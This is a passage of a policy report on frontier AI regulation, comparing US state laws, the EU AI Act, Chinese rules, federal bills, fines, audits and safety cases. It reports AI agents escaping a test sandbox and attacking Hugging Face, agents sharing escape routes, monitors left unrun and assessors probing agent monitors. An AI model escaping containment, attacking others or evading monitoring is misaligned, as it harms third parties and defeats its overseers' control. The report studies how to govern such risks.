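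This is a good answer for start-ups, but it is less convincing for a company in Meta's position, which could reach the frontier and then have to slow down. It also doesn't help customers, who would wait longer for better models. These harms may be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, but the companies that profit from the delay shouldn't make that decision. An independent body could decide what triggers the slowdown and end it once developers had fixed the danger. If the agreement also banned any discussion of prices and let new companies join on equal terms, it would be of little use to a company that wanted a cartel.

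## What do the laws now in force require?

A law is the simplest way to make every company take the same precaution, because companies aren't conspiring with each other when they obey it. The five laws or sets of rules that matter most for frontier developers are those of California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China. New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until January 2027. None of the five limits how fast a company may develop AI.

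Most of the laws now in force require a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let the company decide how demanding the plan is. A similar law on tired lorry drivers would let each haulage firm publish its own daily driving limit and fine any firm that exceeded it, instead of capping driving at 11 hours for everyone. A firm that published a 16-hour limit could then legally have its drivers drive for 16 hours a day.

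### California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets companies choose which safety techniques to use. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The framework must describe the company's approach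 to ten matters, including capability thresholds, protection of unreleased model weights, the risks of using its own models internally, and the use of outside assessors. Because the company only has to describe its approach to using assessors, it could apparently comply while using very few.

With each new model, the company must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

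Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only models that deceive their developer during a test designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. A prosecutor could try to argue that the agents' behaviour counted as deception, but would also have to show that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

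Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely copy California's law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". That description is fair, because a company is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state.

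New York's law differs mainly in its reporting deadline and its oversight. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and large developers will help pay for oversight. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more than anything now in the Act, because the office can use it without new legislation. The office shares enforcement with the attorney general.

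Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, starting in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require this. According to Wilson Sonsini, the audits cover the law's framework requirements, so a company could pass by following a weak plan.

Both states allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

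### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and gives regulators much more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely across the EU, if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

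A Code of Practice, published the month before, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act, but has to find another way to show that it complies.

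Under the EU AI Act, the company still makes the first judgement about how safe its model must be, but unlike in California, a regulator can overrule it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

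### China

China's main binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, date from August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The state also sets numerical thresholds in a 2024 technical standard, under which a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

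But the standard mostly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, rather than the catastrophic risks in California's law. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped during an internal test, the developer might have broken hacking laws, but the measures wouldn't apply to its testing. The measures set no fines of their own, so regulators use the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, and can also suspend a service.

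| Law | Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Who enforces it? | Maximum penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | The company | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Attorney general and a new financial services office | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
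| EU AI Act | The company first, but the AI Office can demand more | AI Office | The higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover; recall of the model | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | The state, mostly for content | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service | August 2023 |

### Would the fines deter anyone?

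A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty (the fine times the chance of paying it). Suppose a company would save $50 million by skipping a safety measure that its framework promises. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if the attorney general caught every offender, the company would come out $49 million ahead.

California's attorney general could claim several violations at once, but would need more than 50 for the penalties to exceed the gain. New York or Illinois would need 18, because the penalty for later violations is $3 million each. SB 53 doesn't specify when one continuing failure counts as multiple violations, so a court might have to decide.

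Legislators deliberately made these fines small. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The old caps wouldn't have deterred a single violation that saved a company $50 million either, but they could have deterred companies from skipping cheaper measures. If skipping a measure saved $5 million, a $10 million fine would deter a company that thought it had a more than 50% chance of paying, while a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the fine were certain.

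The European fine is much larger. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% is $1.5 billion, so the expected fine exceeds a $50 million saving once the chance of paying it is above about 3.3%.

That calculation assumes the maximum fine. If the AI Office typically imposed a tenth of it, the chance of paying would have to exceed 33%. The maximum is also a percentage of turnover, so for a company with turnover below about $1.7 billion, it is less than the $50 million saved. A well-funded start-up could plausibly train a dangerous model before it earned that much.

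A delay is even harder to enforce with fines. A company with a $50 billion turnover takes in about $8.3 billion in two months, the length of Anthropic's wait before Fable 5. If waiting cost the company even a fifth of that, the loss would exceed the largest possible fine. The AI Office's power to take a model off the European market is probably the better deterrent in such a case.

Detection also requires staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The staff's job is easier because a company that refuses a request for information can be fined for the refusal alone, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out.

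### How disclosure is supposed to change conduct

With fines this small, the American laws have to work mainly by getting information to people who can act on it.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, but a published falsehood can also be evidence in a consumer protection case or shareholder lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic are planning share sales, which gives their lawyers good reason to check what the safety teams publish. Managers may also decide that running a promised test is easier than admitting publicly that the company didn't run it.

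Staff are the most likely to know when a published claim is false. California forbids developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

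That protection is strong but covers few people. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it before the bill passed. An engineer outside those roles who happened to find agents sharing escape routes might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois copied California's protections, but New York's Act has none, according to DLA Piper (2026).

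Investors and reporters can compare companies by reading their frameworks and their reports on new models. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the summaries about internal use from public records requests, so outsiders can't read those. The exemption is defensible, because a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker, and companies may be franker in private. But it leaves a small state office to notice the worst problems. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary of incidents, starting in January 2027.

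### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

The state's big case so far rests on older law. On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which he called one of 80 known incidents. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta served a subpoena in September, but his office says OpenAI still hasn't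 answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

A prosecutor has good reason to choose those laws over SB 53, which probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach and whose penalties are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Unlike a fine with a fixed cap, that penalty would grow with the company's gain, though it's unclear whether the state can prove how much OpenAI gained.

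The EU's AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and the Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer in its first four months with those powers. That is too short a time to conclude much, but a company that expects several rounds of dialogue before any fine will consider a fine unlikely.

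### Do the laws only write down what companies already did?

Critics can point out that the California legislature itself acknowledged, in its findings in SB 53, that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill that would have required outside audits and an emergency shutdown capability. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise, which requires transparency instead of regulatory control.

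I think the criticism is mostly right about the content of the plans but wrong about reporting.

Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that companies kept their voluntary White House pledge to share information with the government. The law now requires large developers to send California summaries of their internal risk assessments.

Defenders also argue that the laws stop companies from retreating from their own safety policies. Before SB 53 took effect, a company that ignored its policy risked only bad press. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI did this in 2025, when it released a model in violation of a policy it had published that August. A large developer that did the same today could face a penalty.

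But SB 53 still lets a developer make material changes to its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, more than a month after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments secretly, but does little to stop one that does so openly and gives a reason.

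Like the threat of deceptive-marketing claims, it may even encourage companies to keep their plans vague. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already leaves out some practices that are in the company's voluntary framework. A regulator could counter this by requiring detail. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) list how detailed frameworks are among the choices that will shape for years how California manages risk.

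Letting each company write its own rule creates a deeper problem if companies are racing, because a careful company still loses sales to its rivals. A common rule would prevent that. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better laws, which they think should follow. That is a reasonable defence as long as a later law is passed.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom's advisers have since recommended changes including wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline, but legislators have not yet passed them.

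### What the president has done

Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws while setting up a voluntary federal alternative. In December 2025 he signed an order telling agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws, and to consider withholding some federal funds, including broadband money, from states that have them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, who argued that an executive order can't block states. Congress can override state AI laws but hasn't.

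The order has had little visible effect on the frontier laws. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to sue states, but by May the Commerce Department's list of offending laws had stalled, according to the National Law Review. Meanwhile, New York finalised its Act and Illinois passed one. The threat may still have influenced legislators elsewhere, but that would be hard to observe.

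Federal officials became more interested in testing after Anthropic previewed Mythos in the spring. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began signing voluntary agreements to evaluate models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The White House also considered making developers get government clearance before releasing some models. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs.

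Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI created a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, and reviews began in August. Government testers may find dangers that a developer missed, and a developer that wants federal contracts has some reason to cooperate. But a company can decline without being fined, and the scheme gives the government no power to stop a release if the results are bad.

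## Should governments be able to block a model?

The federal reviews that began in August are officially voluntary. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published that month, says the Trump administration regularly stops companies from releasing frontier models and hasn't said what criteria it uses. If that's right, the government already blocks models. Congress has to decide whether to put that power into law and, if so, who should hold it and who can overrule them.

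### Approval as the price of market access

State laws punish a company only after it breaks a rule and somebody notices. A company that needs approval before releasing a model must give the regulator evidence that the model is safe enough, as drug companies do with a new medicine. If the model would earn $20 million a day, a $10 million safety measure pays for itself by bringing approval forward half a day, even if the developer would bear none of the harm that the measure prevents.

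Requiring approval also makes delay less damaging to a company, because its rivals have to wait too. It doesn't end the race, since each company will want to be first in the queue. It also rewards passing the regulator's tests, which a model could do without being safe. A developer could train a model until it did well on those tests and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere.

A licensing system keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, while an emergency power lets the company sell it unless an official blocks it. This default matters a lot because it determines who has to prove their case. Even if officials ran the same tests in both systems, the company would have to show that its model is safe enough under licensing, while the government would have to show that the model is dangerous under an emergency power.

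### Five proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It defines catastrophe much as California's law does.

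The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Orders would normally also cover later models that the company trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, which would close a loophole.

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with a turnover of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might pay the fine rather than comply. Managers would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order.

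Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different system in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part couldn't release its model. The bill doesn't set a standard for passing the tests, and the department would recommend a permanent system to Congress later.

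Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would regulate AI models like aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure rules were right in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He says the risks are now here, and he wants qualified outsiders to test each powerful model for its ability to help with hacking or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release.

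The analogy is good in that aircraft are useful products that can kill many people if badly designed. But aviation regulators have decades of crash data, and an aeroplane in its hangar can't hurt anyone outside, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. Amodei himself thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials, which would call for stricter rules.

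OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government test models without being able to block their release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so Congress could in effect remove the requirement by underfunding CAISI. The proposal would restrict market access in one way, by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that hadn't been evaluated.

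ARI proposes that the government write minimum standards and send examiners to check that each developer meets them. Senior officials could also halt a model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Each developer's safety framework would have to include conditions for stopping. If the developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled it, which is more like licensing than an emergency power.

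| Proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Government power | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Licensed private verifiers, for the biggest companies | Suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order; prison if wilful |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Keep a model off the market if its developer won't take part | At least $1 million a day |
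| Anthropic (June 2026) | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research | A government agency or authorised private assessors | Block or reverse a release | No fine in Amodei's outline |
| OpenAI (June 2026) | The most capable models | CAISI | Recommend changes | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount |
| ARI (August 2026) | At least 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Set standards; halt development, internal use or release | To be set in the statute |

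Two other bills are simpler. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would also have to build the technical means to obey. This requirement would be a sensible addition to any of the plans above, since an order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out. The bill would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

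Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of their criteria for superintelligence: speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down. Existing models have already done the first two, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a model had to meet.

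### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, designed regulatory markets for governments that can't keep up with the technology they regulate. The government sets a target, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to work out how to meet it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper or more reliable methods. The government takes away the licence of any regulator that fails to meet the target.

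A developer that hires its own private regulator may choose the most lenient one it can find. A regulator that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe looks as good as a careful one until the catastrophe happens. If private inspectors checked restaurants, by contrast, the government could soon spot a bad inspector from the number of sick diners.

The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this system. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate. Smaller developers would need at most an audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too risky, unless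 it had recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

The bill's target is quite weak, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a model likely to speed up cancer research is worth a 1% chance of disaster, and the verifier would have to decide whether that was true.

ARI is also wary of relying on private verifiers, since no healthy market for them exists yet. Under its plan, government examiners would do all the work at first and would always keep some of it. Private verifiers would start work in one area of risk at a time, once officials had certified that there were enough good ones.

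### Capping the risk

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose 75% figure Gan used, favours capping a model's risk. The developer would write a safety case, assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would set the cap. If the cap were 1% and the assessors put the next model's risk at 3%, the developer would have to add safeguards or wait for better safety research before proceeding. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's test, a cap doesn't let a developer offset danger by promising large benefits.

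The group thinks its regime would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both numbers are the forecasters' judgements rather than measurements, and even if they are right, a 40% chance of catastrophe is still terrible.

A cap also needs assessors who can tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. Two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten when estimating the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The cap would also have to cover the whole industry. If three companies each built four models, each with an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11%.

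### Could officials use the power well?

The government may not have the expertise to judge a frontier model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the bill gives one new office, including licensing the verifiers, reviewing every incident report, revising the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. The office also has 180 days to write three sets of rules. That's a fair criticism, but it could be an argument for a bigger office. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI money and staff first and new duties gradually. Officials do know some things that companies don't, because they have classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons.

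Enforcing an approval rule would take less expertise than writing detailed safety instructions, because the company has to produce the evidence. But an official who can't evaluate that evidence will either trust the company or refuse every model.

Rules also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, which seems backwards if dangerous models will need less computation over time. Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. The safety standards could change each cycle but never become less protective, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

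Another worry is that only large companies can afford approval. All five proposals exempt small developers, but it is hard to do so without also exempting some dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would cover only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a start-up that had raised $20 billion and sold almost nothing would be exempt. ARI avoids this problem by counting only computation and training costs.

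The power to block a model would also let an administration punish a company it disliked. Anthropic, which lost Defense Department business after refusing a request, has good reason to want a judge involved. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could get a hearing within the Commerce Department, and the secretary would have to justify the order there. But unless the company had a constitutional claim, no court could intervene until the secretary issued a final order. By then the company might have lost 45 days of sales, so ARI's 72-hour limit gives better protection.

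The current informal system protects companies least, because they can't easily challenge unpublished criteria. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still claim another reason, but a company could sue if the real reason was catastrophic risk. A written power with limits could therefore expose companies to less political pressure than they face now.

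### Models used only inside the company

A rule that covered only releases would miss breaches like the one at Hugging Face. It could also encourage companies to keep their best models private, because a company that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one.

A weakness of OpenAI's blueprint is that a similar breach during a test might not trigger an evaluation or an incident report. The blueprint calls for evaluation before public release and incident reports about "deployed models", though outside assessors would periodically review internal use. Amodei's position has become stricter since June, when he wrote mainly about release. His November outline includes compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, according to Common Dreams.

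The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Commerce would therefore probably have heard about the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI, which had no duty to tell California. But officials could stop a model only if they found a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. Under this bill, developers would have had to report most of the incidents in 2026, but officials probably could not have blocked the models involved.

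Requiring approval for every internal use would be impractical, because researchers constantly start new experiments. ARI proposes quarterly confidential reports on how far a company has automated its AI research, plus an extra report within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that people check. Officials could use these figures to see when human oversight was becoming a formality, and then send in examiners.

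### After the elections

None of these proposals has become law, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will expire. In September the best prospect seemed to be a Senate bill from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who thought no other AI safety bill could pass before 2027. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The senators hadn't decided who would test the models.

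From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Wiblin thinks they could probably get those votes for an AI bill. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting and kill switches, might get that much support.

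Three bills are now competing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, so that no company could release an advanced model without approval.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
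- The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards.

Hashim calls SAFE the strongest bill, and it is the only one that deals directly with pacing. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This comes closest to the common rule that the racing models support. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the bill wouldn't take effect for 18 months. At the rate Anthropic has been replacing its top public model, that is long enough for about seven new versions.

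Congress also has to decide whether federal law will displace state AI laws, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). A June 2026 House draft proposed a three-year freeze, which 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

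The original FRONTIER Act was narrower, but it would still have stopped states from imposing their own rules on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets. The act would have left in place laws that apply to every business, so California could probably have continued its lawsuit against OpenAI.

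Industry groups want one national rulebook. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument for a single rulebook is reasonable for AI laws in general, since states enacted 131 of them in 2025, but it is much weaker for the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and place most of their duties on a handful of very large companies.

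Schruers's side is losing in the House. On 19 November, Trahan switched to "floor preemption", under which state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal law. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three new bills would override stronger state laws, though the Senate's September draft would have overridden state laws. Under this approach, one large state could raise the standard for the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to run a different safety programme for each state.

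A floor will also cause arguments about which law is stronger. Suppose a state gives companies 24 hours to report a narrow set of incidents, while Congress gives them 72 hours to report a much wider set. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which is more protective. If the bill doesn't specify who, the courts will have to decide, and a company could spend years disputing which rule it has to follow.

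## Who checks the companies, and can the checks be trusted?

Illinois's audits, the accord's outside auditors and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers can only work if outsiders can find out what happens inside a company. Until this year, third-party assessors generally tested models by sending them questions over the internet and took the company's word for much of the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first "embedded" assessment to March 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks. The employee attacked some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

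### What an assessor can check

An assessor can test a model's behaviour without visiting the company, but needs more than the public version, because safeguards hide what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a version without guardrails and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. Even so, METR warned that the model's result on a set of software tasks depended heavily on METR's judgement calls. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the write-up before METR could publish it.

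Assessors need records and interviews to check a company's procedures. A policy may require someone to review every alert about a misbehaving agent, while the log contains alerts that nobody opened. In June, OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on its hacking tests. An assessor testing the company's models over the internet could not have discovered this, but one who could compare the monitoring records with a list of current experiments might have.

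Security checks need more sensitive access. To find out whether a thief could copy the weights or an agent could leave its sandbox, the assessor has to see how the company restricts access and then try to get past the restrictions. Companies are reluctant to allow this because the details would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has examined the controls on a company's agents before an incident.

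Checking whether a company's statements are true is even harder, especially a statement that something doesn't exist. For example, an assessor has to account for nearly all of a company's computing power to confirm that the company has no secret model more powerful than the one being tested.

Assessors can also get the details right and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is safe but miss an internal version with fewer restrictions and more tools. Or the company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, and withdraw a finding once the facts behind it change.

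### Levels of assurance

Two audits can both report no serious problems yet justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What an outsider could conclude | What could stay hidden |
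| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, tested remotely, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring danger in this system | Abilities that take expert effort to draw out; gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of several systems' inner workings, incident records, safety cases, staff from several teams | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release rules, where the auditor looked | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
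| High (AAL-3) | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to its limits even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

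The biggest difference is between moderate and high assurance. An auditor offering moderate assurance can catch carelessness, but has to assume the company isn't lying. That assumption may be reasonable if the company invited the auditor in, but it is much less reasonable if the company would have to delay a valuable model when the auditor found something.

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for frontier developers in general, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they thought that high assurance would be very difficult to achieve and that very high assurance would be infeasible, though investment might make both possible in 2027.

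Secrecy, missing technical tools and a shortage of qualified people are harder problems for audits than cost. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.5% of a $1 billion annual AI research budget.

### How a safety case works

A safety case tells the assessor what the company is relying on. OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, can be laid out as one. The main claim would be that OpenAI's models are not covertly working against their developers. Apollo will test four smaller claims, which thezvi quotes:

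1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
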